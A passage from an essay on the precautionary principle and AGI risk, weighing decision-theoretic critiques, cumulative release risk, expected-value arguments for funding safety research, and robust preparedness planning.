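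Limiting the principle to plausible threats is a weaker answer to Sunstein, because a precaution and the danger it addresses can both be credible threats. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, gives the example of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. An official may have good reason to think it would make a climate catastrophe less likely, and also to fear that such a radical measure would cause an unforeseen disaster. Neither threat is far-fetched, so the limit doesn't settle the matter. The official can still judge which is more likely without exact figures, but the principle would then have to include some way of comparing likelihoods.

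The same difficulty arises for a ban on AGI, which would delay medicines and so lead to deaths. Because that harm is plausible and serious, supporters of a ban have to show that the danger they want to prevent is worse. Spending a few million dollars on testing or research poses no comparable threat, unless someone can show that it is likely to backfire. That spending would violate the principle only if every harm counted, however small, including the harm of not spending the money on malaria nets.

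### Two acts with the same risk

In 2002 the philosopher Martin Peterson, with Sandin and colleagues, defended the precautionary principle in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, denying that it was absolutist or vaguer than other principles for making decisions. In 2006 Peterson argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that no version of it can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. His argument doesn't require exact probabilities. It assumes that people can rank outcomes from best to worst, treat those below some point as fatal, and judge which of two outcomes is more likely.

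Under one version Peterson considers, people should prefer whichever of two acts is less likely to have a fatal outcome, and should be indifferent between them if the likelihoods are equal.

To see what is wrong with this, suppose a town has to choose between two designs for a chemical plant:

| Design | Catastrophe | Poor result | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1% | 60% | 39% |
| Efficient | 1% | 39% | 60% |

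Both designs carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and the efficient design is better because it is more likely to work well. But the clause about equal risks requires the town to be indifferent between them.

This breaks a basic rule of choice that Peterson calls covariance, under which an act is better, other things being equal, if its bad outcomes are less likely. More exactly, if an act has two possible outcomes and the worse one is more likely, people should prefer an act that swaps them, so that the better outcome happens wherever the worse one would have, and vice versa. Swapping the good and poor results of the basic design produces the efficient design, so the town should prefer the efficient design rather than be indifferent between the two.

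The conflict depends entirely on the clause about equal risks. Without it, the principle doesn't apply to choices between equally dangerous acts, and the town can choose the better plant. The clause isn't even cautious. Suppose one plant has a 0.9 percent chance of killing everyone in the region and a 0.1 percent chance of killing a few hundred people, while another has a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone and a 0.9 percent chance of killing a few hundred. Each has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, so the clause requires the town to be indifferent between them. None of the official texts contains such a clause, and supporters of precaution lose nothing by dropping it.

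Some defenders of the principle objected instead that Peterson had left out the cases where people need precaution most, because the argument assumed that people can compare any two options. But two values may be incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale and that neither is better than the other or exactly as good. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) gives the example of whether to slow down AI research, which might help prevent human extinction but might also delay large improvements in millions of lives. People may have no settled view about how to weigh these outcomes. They may also be too uncertain to say which of two outcomes is more likely.

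Stewart proves that the contradiction remains even so. The proof allows gaps in people's judgements of likelihood and replaces the ranking of options with a less demanding choice function, which specifies only which available options are acceptable. Someone torn between health and liberty might accept either of two policies, one better for health and the other for liberty, without thinking them equally good. The clause about equal risks still makes both plants acceptable, and covariance still makes only the efficient one acceptable. The clause therefore leads to a contradiction even with incommensurable values and deep uncertainty, though Stewart grants that defenders may prefer to drop the clause.

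### Trading some safety for other benefits

Stewart's second theorem is a bigger problem for supporters of precaution, because it doesn't use the clause about equal risks. It applies to a version of the principle that Peterson thought too weak for any supporter to reject. This version rules out an act that is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause a catastrophe, if the two possible catastrophes are equally bad and neither is too unlikely to matter.

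Peterson had argued that even this conflicts with accepting trade-offs between risk and benefit. His condition was that if a good outcome becomes less likely and a mediocre one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for the loss. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates the condition with a pair of gambles adapted from Steel:

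| Gain or loss | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Modified probability | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

The modified gamble makes both the best prize and the worst loss less likely, and its expected value is still zero. Steel objected that people without numerical estimates can't say, except arbitrarily, which changes would exactly offset each other.

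Stewart shows that exact compensation is unnecessary. The theorem assumes only that, in at least one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, the act that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. Suppose one farming technology has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and another has a 2 percent chance, and that this difference counts as sufficient. The precautionary version rules out the second technology, even if it is far more likely to end world hunger. Anyone who would accept the second technology for that benefit, or make any other trade of this kind, has to give up the precautionary version.

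The proof is short because one assumption rules out every act that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe, and the other permits at least one. It shows that people must decide whether any benefit could justify so much added risk, more than it reveals a hidden flaw in precaution. If "catastrophe" includes a thousand deaths a year, most people already accept such trades, because they allow cars, but they may feel differently about human extinction.

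Peterson was also wrong to think that every supporter has to accept this version. The Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures, and Resnik's principle calls only for reasonable ones. If a measure would halve the risk of a catastrophe but ruin the country that adopted it, neither text clearly requires the measure. Steel, however, accepts that this version follows from his principle, so he has to reject the trade-off.

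The theorem matters for a ban on AGI when supporters of the ban argue that no benefit could justify the added risk of extinction. It doesn't affect an ordinary case for research, in which a donor gives up a small amount of money for what may be a worthwhile reduction in risk. That donor is already making a trade-off and has no reason to forbid other trade-offs.

### Boyer-Kassem's replies

Boyer-Kassem published his defence of the principle before Stewart's theorems, which answer some of it. He objects, among other things, that Peterson assumes people can list the possible outcomes of their acts. Some of the best-known arguments for precaution come from dangers that took people by surprise, such as chlorofluorocarbons' damage to the ozone layer and the human form of mad cow disease. Stewart answers that the list can be rough and provisional, and doubts that the principle has any interesting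 use if people can't specify outcomes at all. Stewart is right about decision rules, because someone who has no idea what two acts might lead to can't say which is safer. General resilience may still help against surprises, but people can support it without such a rule.

Boyer-Kassem also argues that the trade-off condition conflicts with supporters' belief that fatal outcomes are different in kind from ordinary ones, and that no amount of ordinary benefit can make up for them. Supporters of precaution can therefore reject the condition, which removes the contradiction. He adds that balancing an economic gain in one place against deaths in another may be unfair, and that a theory of choice shouldn't assume people can always do so.

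These points work better against Peterson's condition, which covers all acts, than against Stewart's, which requires only one pair. An act can also be acceptable in Stewart's sense without being comparable in value to the alternative. A supporter of precaution can still deny that such a pair exists, but this position is extreme, and appealing to incommensurable values isn't enough to defend it.

Boyer-Kassem's most inventive reply is that Peterson misstated the principle. Suppose a nuclear power plant is leaking, and a team can repair it by either of two methods. The first will kill the team if one particular device has failed, and the chance of that is 10 percent. The second will kill them if any of six other devices has failed, with a 4 percent chance for each and no chance that more than one has failed. The total risk of death is 10 percent with the first method and 24 percent with the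 second, so any cautious person would choose the first. But Peterson's version compares only the most likely fatal possibility for each act, 10 percent against 4 percent, so it recommends the second.

This is a good objection to Peterson's wording. Stewart's version avoids it by adding together all the circumstances in which the catastrophe would happen, and by covering only acts with a single catastrophic outcome. Boyer-Kassem conjectures that a rule would be coherent if it considered the likelihood and badness of every fatal outcome, but he doesn't supply such a rule.

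### Avoiding catastrophe first

Bartha and DesRoches supplied a coherent rule in 2021, and Steel and Bartha developed it in 2023. The rule is called lexical because it ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Under it, people first choose whatever makes a catastrophe least likely, and they consider ordinary costs and benefits only to break a tie.

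Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out the mathematics. Each outcome gets two scores. The first, u<sub>1</sub>, is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The second, u<sub>2</sub>, measures ordinary costs and benefits. Each act therefore has two expected values, EU<sub>1</sub> and EU<sub>2</sub>. Since u<sub>1</sub> can only be −1 or 0, an act with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe has an EU<sub>1</sub> of −0.01. People should choose act B over act A if:

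- EU<sub>1</sub>(B) is greater than EU<sub>1</sub>(A), or
- EU<sub>1</sub>(B) equals EU<sub>1</sub>(A), and EU<sub>2</sub>(B) is greater than EU<sub>2</sub>(A).

The two chemical plants tie on EU<sub>1</sub>, so the town compares their ordinary results and picks the efficient one. The rule satisfies all the standard axioms of expected utility theory except continuity, the assumption that no outcome is so bad that people should refuse every gamble that might lead to it. A precautionary rule can therefore be consistent, and Peterson's title is too strong, but this doesn't show that anyone should follow the rule.

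Stefánsson's main objection is that under the lexical rule, a tiny difference in the chance of extinction can determine the whole decision. In 2008 some critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy humanity. Courts dismissed their lawsuits, and CERN pointed out in its safety review that similar collisions had happened many times in nature. CERN was almost certainly right, but it couldn't be 100 percent certain. Under the lexical rule, even the slightest extra chance of extinction would have been enough reason to cancel the experiment, whatever its scientific benefits.

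If the solution is to ignore chances below an exact cut-off, one more dissenting professor could raise CERN's estimate from just below it to just above it, and then no benefit could justify the experiment. An exact cut-off for the size of the harm causes the same problem. Suppose a government decides that a pandemic becomes catastrophic when a certain number of patients need intensive care. If an unreliable adviser predicts one patient more than everyone else and this brings the total to that number, no economic gain could justify avoiding a lockdown.

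A vague cut-off is more natural but leads to other problems. In another of Stefánsson's examples, God offers a government a richer economy in return for a negligible chance of human extinction. The government accepts, and God keeps offering slightly more money for a slightly higher chance. No single step seems to turn a negligible chance into a serious one, so the government prefers each offer to the one before. Eventually the chance is clearly too high, and the government prefers the first offer to the last, which makes its preferences circular. It could avoid this by holding that neither of two neighbouring offers is permissible once the cut-off becomes unclear, but then it can't choose at all, which was Sunstein's complaint about strong precaution.

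Bartha and DesRoches defend the rule mainly as an accurate model of how people reason about precautions in real cases. They also argue that people facing a possible catastrophe often don't know the probabilities and values well enough to calculate expected utility, so a simpler rule may serve them better. Stefánsson accepts that a simpler rule may be better for them, and that his examples require unrealistically exact predictions. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction, which would make it easier to say where catastrophe begins.

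For AGI, though, the lexical rule's sensitivity to tiny probabilities is a serious weakness. The rule would require people to fund research at almost any cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and to refuse it, even for free, if it raised the chance by that much. Nobody can estimate the effects of research that precisely, so the rule is little use to a donor with a few million dollars. It also supports a permanent ban on AGI if a ban makes extinction least likely, no matter how many people would die for lack of better medicines.

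Stewart suggests reversing the order. People first keep only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one of the probabilities they consider reasonable. From these, they choose the option whose lowest expected value across those probabilities is highest.

To take an example with invented figures, suppose a government must decide whether to halt development of a new kind of AI, allow it with controls, or allow it without them. Reasonable estimates of the chance that the AI is dangerous range from 1 to 10 percent. If it is safe, developing it is worth 10 without controls and 8 with them. If it is dangerous, developing it without controls leads to a catastrophe worth −100. Controls prevent four out of five such catastrophes, and the outcome is then worth 0. A halt is worth 0 in every case.

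| Policy | Expected value if the chance of danger is 1% | Expected value if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Develop without controls | 8.9 | −1.0 |
| Develop with controls | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

A halt isn't the best policy at any probability in the range, so the government discards it. Of the other two, development with controls has the better minimum (5.2 against −1), so the government chooses that. Under the lexical rule, the government would have chosen the halt, the only policy with no chance of catastrophe.

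Stewart's order seems better for most public decisions, because it requires that a precaution's benefits outweigh its harms on at least one reasonable estimate. But the result depends on which estimates count as reasonable. If the government couldn't rule out a 50 percent chance of danger, the lowest expected values would be −45 without controls, −6 with controls and 0 for a halt. The halt would then pass the first step and be chosen at the second. People who disagree about how dangerous AGI is will therefore often disagree about a halt, even if they follow the same rule.

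### One release or twenty

A precautionary principle usually applies once a threat is serious and likely enough. But large risks often build up from many decisions that each add very little. Thoma (2022) argues in *Time for caution* that the principle can prevent such risks only if it limits what people do over time, and the usual versions don't specify how. Kate Vredenburgh applies this argument to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Each slightly more advanced system may add very little to the risk of extinction, although together they add a lot.

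Suppose AI companies plan twenty releases, each with an independent 0.3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the principle applies to any risk above 1 percent. A regulator who examines the releases one at a time will approve them all. But the chance of at least one catastrophe across all twenty is 1 − 0.997<sup>20</sup>, or about 5.8 percent, so a regulator who examines the whole series will demand precautions. The cumulative risk is about 0.9 percent after three releases and passes the threshold with the fourth, at about 1.2 percent.

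Even someone who accepts the threshold would find it hard to stop after the third release. Real thresholds are vague, so no single release seems to cross them. People also tend to ignore risks that are already in the past. Once three releases have turned out to be safe, they consider only the 0.3 percent risk that the next one adds, and they can reason the same way before the fifth release and the twentieth. Thoma concludes that a principle meant to stop people from putting off precautions can encourage them to do so.

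The regulator could set a limit for the whole series. To keep the total risk of twenty releases below 1 percent, each would have to carry a risk of no more than about 0.05 percent. The regulator would need to know roughly how many releases there will be and count those from every company. If ten companies each made two releases with a risk of 0.3 percent per release, each company's total would be only 0.6 percent, and a regulator who assessed the companies separately would approve all twenty.

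Stefánsson had already proved that the problem is a general one for principles that allow some trade-offs. If people ignore any risk below a threshold, they can't safely assess policies or products one by one. They would have to evaluate at once everything they will ever consider, which is impossible. If they instead ignore small differences in risk, their preferences can be circular. Someone who ignores differences of less than 1 percentage point will prefer one useful release to none, two to one, and so on up to twenty. But twenty releases are 5.8 percentage points riskier than none, so they will also prefer none to twenty.

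The lexical rule has no threshold, so it avoids this problem, but only by forbidding the first release if releasing nothing is safer. Expected value also has no threshold. If the benefits of each release outweigh its share of the risk, the benefits of the series will normally outweigh the total risk.

Vredenburgh concludes that the principle doesn't determine whether to assess one release or the whole series. The two approaches lead to different decisions, so regulators can't find a policy that both support. Their choice will depend on factors like how far ahead they happen to look. Because the response to climate change has been slow, Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will look far enough ahead to ban dangerous AI.

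A risk below the threshold doesn't trigger the principle, so Vredenburgh goes too far in suggesting that the principle, applied to a single release, would probably require the company to go ahead because the risk is small and the benefits are large. The benefits may be a good reason to go ahead, but the principle doesn't prevent a regulator from being stricter because of the total risk.

Supporters of precaution must still justify what they include in the total, because almost any activity will exceed a threshold if they group enough of it together. They could, for example, count all the chemical plants built this century as one activity. They have a fairly good reason for grouping AI systems, since each model builds on earlier ones and a few companies make most of the advanced systems. It would be harder to justify including every program that uses machine learning.

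Bans and limits on releases therefore depend heavily on scope, but much modest preparation doesn't, because people can study the risk of a whole series of releases without first deciding which ones to allow. Vredenburgh gives the example of banks, which gradually reduced their cash reserves before the global financial crisis. No single reduction caused the crisis, and while most banks were sound, one that ran short could borrow from another. Central banks now run stress tests to see how banks would cope with sudden shocks. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar ways to measure how vulnerable society is becoming as it relies on more AI systems.

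The costs of precautions can add up just as risks do. Twenty research programmes at $50 million each cost $1 billion. A donor who approves each programme because it is cheap could make the same mistake as a regulator who approves each release because it is nearly safe.

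## The case for preparing on other grounds

Someone can think the precautionary principle is a bad rule and still want society to prepare for AGI. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis may favour preparation, especially if it gives bad outcomes extra weight, and some measures would be worthwhile even if AGI never came. Bouchard's complaint still applies without the principle, though, because people need some reason to think that a particular research programme would help.

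### Expected value

In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, the essayist Tomasik rejects the popular idea that people should assume the worst until someone proves otherwise. Suppose an early study suggests that pesticide A causes cancer, while a similar study finds no such sign for pesticide B. Neither result is certain, so a regulator who assumes the worst must restrict both equally. Tomasik would instead estimate the chance that each causes cancer, giving A, for example, 90 percent and B 40 percent. These figures are rough, but treating both chances as 100 percent is also a rough estimate.

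Tomasik still recommends great caution with technologies unlike any that came before, such as molecular nanotechnology. If such a technology works, people can use it for billions of years, so a slow start loses little, and if it goes wrong, the damage may be permanent. This reasoning would also apply to AGI, but it suits people who care mainly about the very long run, since someone with an incurable disease has a reason to hurry.

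*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), an article for the Institute for Law and AI, argues that American regulators should quantify costs and benefits even when human extinction is possible. It argues that precaution gives officials little more guidance than "Do something!" No policy makes a pandemic impossible, so an official who wants to avoid the worst case must still decide which measures to fund and how much to spend on each.

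Like Milton Friedman, Phillips-Robins argues that people's choices always imply probabilities, and concludes that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking. That conclusion goes too far, because a choice shows only that someone thinks a probability is above or below some level. A donor who funds a project must think its chance of success is high enough, but may have no more precise estimate than that.

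How high is high enough? Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AGI will kill all 8 billion people, and that a $100 million research programme has some chance of preventing this if it would otherwise happen. The donor could instead give the money to a malaria charity that saves a life for every $5,000, or 20,000 lives in all. If the research has a 1 in 100 chance of working, it saves an expected 0.01 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives. The result changes enormously if only that last chance changes:

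| Chance that the research prevents the catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Compared with the malaria charity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 800,000 | 40 times as many |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 | 4 times as many |
| 1 in 4,000 | 20,000 | The same |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | Fewer than half as many |
| 1 in 100,000 | 800 | One twenty-fifth as many |

Bouchard could reply that nobody knows which row is correct, and the calculation gives no way of finding out. The calculation does show that the research needs only a 1 in 4,000 chance of working, which supporters may reasonably think a well-designed programme has. But they also have to consider whether the research could backfire. In 99 percent of cases no catastrophe was coming, so even a 1 in 100,000 chance that the research causes one in those cases would mean about 79,000 expected deaths. That would cancel nearly all the benefit of a 1 in 1,000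 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Phillips-Robins recognises that a tiny probability of an enormous benefit can dominate calculations like this, and wants officials to support the numbers with a plausible explanation in words. Statistics also gives a reason to distrust large claims. Suppose most projects of some kind do roughly zero net good, give or take 1 unit, and a study finds that a new project does 10 units of good, give or take 3. If the projects' benefits and the study's errors both follow bell curves, combining the study with past experience gives an expected benefit of about 1 unit. If an advocate claims that another project does 1,000 units of good, give or take 300, the same method gives only about 0.01 units, because such an uncertain claim should barely change the estimate based on past projects.

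That helps explain why an applicant who says that studying the *Tao Te Ching* might save the world shouldn't get a grant just for promising so much. But the result depends on the bell curves. Death tolls from pandemics don't follow one, since the worst few pandemics cause most of the deaths, and if the benefits of research are similarly uneven, large claims deserve more credit. A researcher can also make a claim less uncertain by explaining how the work would help and testing parts of the explanation. Supporters who appeal to expected value therefore have much the same task that Bouchard set them.

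### A budget for a whole country

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses similar reasoning to estimate what share of national income should go to reducing the danger. A quick version of the estimate multiplies three numbers. The first is 0.01, which assumes that raising spending by 1 percent lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. The second is the risk of extinction, assumed to be 1 percent. The third is 180, because American officials value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The product, 0.01 × 1% × 180, is 1.8 percent of GDP.

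In a fuller model, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. If the spending were only a fifth as effective, the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the simulations.

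The figures in this March 2025 draft are inconsistent. Jones values removing all of the removable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP. Removing half of it is therefore worth 30 percent of a year's GDP, yet it costs a full year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about 1.6 years' GDP, far more than Jones says removing all of it is worth. The model appears to measure the benefit in years of income and the cost in decades of income. If both are in years, even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the baseline recommendation should be zero. The quick estimate falls to about 0.18 percent of GDP a year over the decade.

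That is still about $50 billion a year, nearly 30 times the safety giving expected for 2026. Jones's calculation includes only Americans alive today, and adding even one future generation would make the first dollars of spending worthwhile again. But the result depends as much on how effective the spending is as on the value of the lives, and Jones assumes that effectiveness instead of deriving it from evidence about safety research.

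### Counting bad outcomes for more

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks people may reasonably care more about bad outcomes than their probabilities suggest. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes replacing expected value with risk-weighted expected utility, where utility measures how much someone values an outcome. For a choice with two possible outcomes, the formula is:

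REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is a function describing the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p<sup>2</sup>, so a 50 percent chance of the better outcome gets a weight of only 25 percent. With more than two outcomes, the person starts with the utility of the worst and adds each successive increase in utility, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

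In Buchak's example, a student values success in music at 10, success in law at 1 and failure in either at 0:

| Career | Chance of success | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility, if r(p) = p<sup>2</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 10% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Law | 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Music has slightly higher expected utility, but the cautious student chooses law. Unlike someone following maximin, this student would choose music if success in it were worth about 98 or more.

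Buchak applies the formula to a choice between two climate policies. Unrestricted industry leaves future people with a 5 percent chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and a 95 percent chance of an outcome worth 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1 percent but lowers the value of the other outcome to 0. Unrestricted industry has the higher expected utility, −25 against −100. With r(p) = p<sup>2.5</sup>, the values become about −764 for industry and −248 for limiting emissions, so limiting emissions ranks higher.

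People may take such risks for themselves, but Buchak argues that they should be very cautious on behalf of others whose attitude to risk they don't know. A driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken should ask the passengers before setting off, but doesn't need their permission to repair the belts and arrive late. Future people can't give permission, so climate policy should assume that they are about as cautious as a reasonable person can be. The argument fits AGI less well, because if AGI killed everyone in the next decade, most of the victims would be people alive now, and governments can ask them what risks they would accept.

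Extra caution does little to settle whether to fund research. Buchak thinks r(p) = p<sup>2.5</sup> is close to the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. When the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, that attitude gives a small reduction in the chance about 2.5 times the weight it would have without the extra caution. The $100 million programme would then need roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of working to be worth funding, instead of 1 in 4,000. That is a small difference when plausible estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. If the programme can't work at all, no amount of caution makes it worthwhile, and if it might backfire, extra caution gives more weight to that risk too.

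Attitudes to risk make a much bigger difference to whether anyone should build AGI. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers how large a one-time chance of extinction people should accept for much faster economic growth. The answer is 33 percent with a standard mild aversion to risk, but 2 percent or less with a stronger aversion, because people who are already rich gain little from buying more and would rather live longer to enjoy what they have. If AI also halved death rates, even a strongly risk-averse person might accept 25 percent.

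### Mixing the best and worst cases

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes Buchak's kind of caution from aversion to ambiguity, in which people assume unfavourable probabilities because they don't know the real ones. The article prefers the first as a basis for precaution. The legal scholar Daniel Farber takes the second approach. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, calls his rule the α-precautionary principle. It assigns each option a cost of:

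αH<sub>W</sub> + (1 − α)H<sub>B</sub>

H<sub>W</sub> is the harm in the worst case worth considering, H<sub>B</sub> is the harm in the best case, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures pessimism. At α = 1 only the worst case counts. Farber likes the rule because officials only have to decide what the best and worst plausible outcomes are and how pessimistic they should be.

If unchecked climate change might do $1 trillion of harm or none, a person who gives the worst case a weight of α = 0.5 should be willing to pay $500 billion to avoid it. Farber then supposes that the worst case is the end of civilisation, at a cost of $1,000 trillion, and the best case is a benefit of $1 trillion. Even an optimist with α = 0.01 would put the cost at about $9 trillion (0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1). Nanotechnology has a much better best case, including cancer treatments and clean water, so Farber would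 let its development continue while researchers studied the dangers and regulators restricted public exposure.

AGI has a worst case like climate change's and a best case at least as good as nanotechnology's. If the worst case costs $1,000 trillion and the best is worth $100 trillion, under the rule anyone with an α above about 0.09 should want to stop AGI. If the best case is also worth $1,000 trillion, the threshold rises to 0.5, and the rule doesn't determine whose α is right.

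The rule is even less helpful to supporters of research. As under maximin, the research fails in the worst case, and in the best case AGI would have been safe without it. A $100 million programme makes both cases worse by $100 million, so the rule rejects it whatever the value of α. Farber also allows officials to compare expected harms under rival scientific models instead of single outcomes. This helps supporters only if the research works under the most pessimistic model. If officials take seriously a model in which AGI is very dangerous and the research is useless, that model becomes the worst case and the rule again rejects the programme. Bouchard's complaint is then decisive unless someone can rule that model out.

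### When a range is enough

Sometimes people can decide without knowing either the probabilities or how pessimistic to be. Sunstein gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits ranging from $150 million to $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall, but even the lowest figure exceeds the cost, so the government should adopt the rule. This method, called breakeven analysis, can also count against precaution. If a new use of AI would cost society $500 million and bring benefits ranging from $600 million to $500 billion, the government shouldn't ban it.

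The method fails when the range extends to both sides of the breakeven point. Sunstein imagines a technology that could cost anywhere from nothing to $900 billion, or cause human extinction, and whose benefits could be anywhere from zero to $900 billion or more. Without probabilities, comparing these ranges doesn't show whether to allow the technology. Safety research has the same problem, because it could do harm, achieve nothing or save everyone.

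A donor can still work out how likely success would have to be. On the assumptions of the malaria example, a $4 million project needs a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, a $100 million programme needs 1 in 4,000, and a $10 billion programme needs 1 in 40. Bouchard's "low millions" could therefore pay for quite speculative work, while anyone asking for billions should have a much better account of why the work would succeed. This calculation is useful, but it again leaves the donor to judge the actual chance of success.

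In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that when uncertainty is unbounded, regulators can't prevent harms nobody can foresee, so they should concentrate on compensating people afterwards, for instance through insurance. That makes sense for a faulty medical chatbot, but it does nothing about extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

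### Measures worth having anyway

If nobody can say whether a danger is real, one approach is to look for measures that would be worthwhile even if it isn't. In *Beneficial Precaution*, a law article from Vanderbilt University, Rubin uses climate change as a model. During the about three decades when specialists disagreed about it, governments could have built mass transit and efficient buildings, which would have been useful either way. Rubin recommends similar measures for the "Singularity", which he defines as the point at which machines design, build and operate other machines. He would retrain unemployed people for service jobs, spend more on the arts, and change education to prepare people for leisure as well as work.

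These measures don't depend on any theory of alignment, so they largely avoid Bouchard's complaint. They also do little to prevent extinction, because Rubin is mainly worried that mass unemployment would destroy democracy. Some assumptions about AI remain, since retraining people for service jobs prepares them for advanced AI only if it can't do those jobs too. Stronger cyber defences and protection against pandemics are better examples for people who fear a catastrophe.

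Robust decision-making is a more systematic way to find such measures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a method for planning when people can't rely on a best estimate of the future. Planners test each plan against many possible futures, find where it fails, and revise it until it does tolerably well in most of them. They may score a plan by its results or, as in the example of the dying lake, by its regret.

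A simple version with invented scores out of 10 might look like this:

| Plan | AGI develops from present models | AGI works in some other way | AGI never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on aligning language models | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Stronger cyber defences | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Government experts who can test AI | 6 | 4 | 3 |

If "tolerable" means at least 3, planners would reject the research, although it has the highest score in the table. But someone who expects its results to carry over to other kinds of AGI might raise the 1 to a 4, and someone who thinks the research also makes ordinary chatbots more reliable might raise the 2 to a 3. With both changes, the research would pass. Planners can use the method to see where they disagree, but not to settle the disagreement.

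Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tried a method of this kind on AI. They point out that Britain's official list of risks ranked pandemic influenza first from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations didn't allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. Preparing for the most likely threat can fail if the actual threat differs in just one way.

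The team therefore deliberately chose varied scenarios. They considered four threats: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentrations of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each threat, they looked for scenarios covering all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then asked what abilities a government would need, and rated how well each would work and how much it might harm others. An ability counted as "no-regret" in a scenario if it was at least moderately effective and didn't have the worst side effects.

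Mobilising government institutions and working jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. But when the team counted only abilities that would stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32 percent. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities they rated had no substitute, so a gap in any one of those 12 could ruin the response.

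In this small trial, the team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities on their list, none more than twice, and they don't put much weight on the rankings. "No-regret" is also misleading, because every scenario was an AI crisis and the rating didn't include what an ability costs. An emergency team that is useful in every crisis might still be a waste of money if none occurs. To show that a measure is worth having even if no crisis occurs, planners have to include scenarios in which the danger never appears.

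*AI Preparedness*, by the think tank CFG, tests policies for Europe against five futures, from a "Plateau", in which progress slows, to a "Takeoff", in which AI fully automates its own development. Evaluators scored more than forty policies, and CFG kept twenty that it judged strong in all five futures. These policies include cyber defence, hiring AI experts into government and investing in the science of AI safety.

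The scores are still opinions, and they depend on what the evaluators wanted. CFG was looking for policies that strengthen Europe's position, so its list includes a publicly governed laboratory able to train some of the most advanced models. Someone who mainly fears AGI might consider that laboratory part of the danger. There is also little evidence to check such scores against. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of existing measures as uncertain. It too relies on expert judgement, gathered by questioning 24 American specialists.

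Robust planning is most convincing when it recommends general abilities instead of particular technical solutions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend government expertise, better ways of testing AI, systems for tracking its progress and forums where countries can coordinate. These should be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it works quite differently from present systems. The report also warns against the common shortcut of justifying any extra spending on the grounds that preparing too little would be so much worse than preparing too much, an argument that, taken to extremes, supports almost any budget.

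Alignment research can pass a robustness test for reasons that have little to do with solving alignment. CFG recommends investing in safety science partly because it would give Europe technical credibility and more influence over international standards, and those benefits don't depend on a correct theory of AGI. But a government that funds research for influence should judge the research by the influence it brings, and would have no particular reason to expect AGI to be safer as a result.

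## How credible a threat must be, and whether AI meets the standard

Stronger cyber defences would be worthwhile even if AGI were harmless, but a long pause in its development makes sense only if the danger is credible. The precautionary principle doesn't require proof of danger, but it can't cover every disaster someone imagines. Its supporters therefore need a plausibility threshold, the minimum support a threat must have before people should guard against it.

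### Why there has to be a threshold

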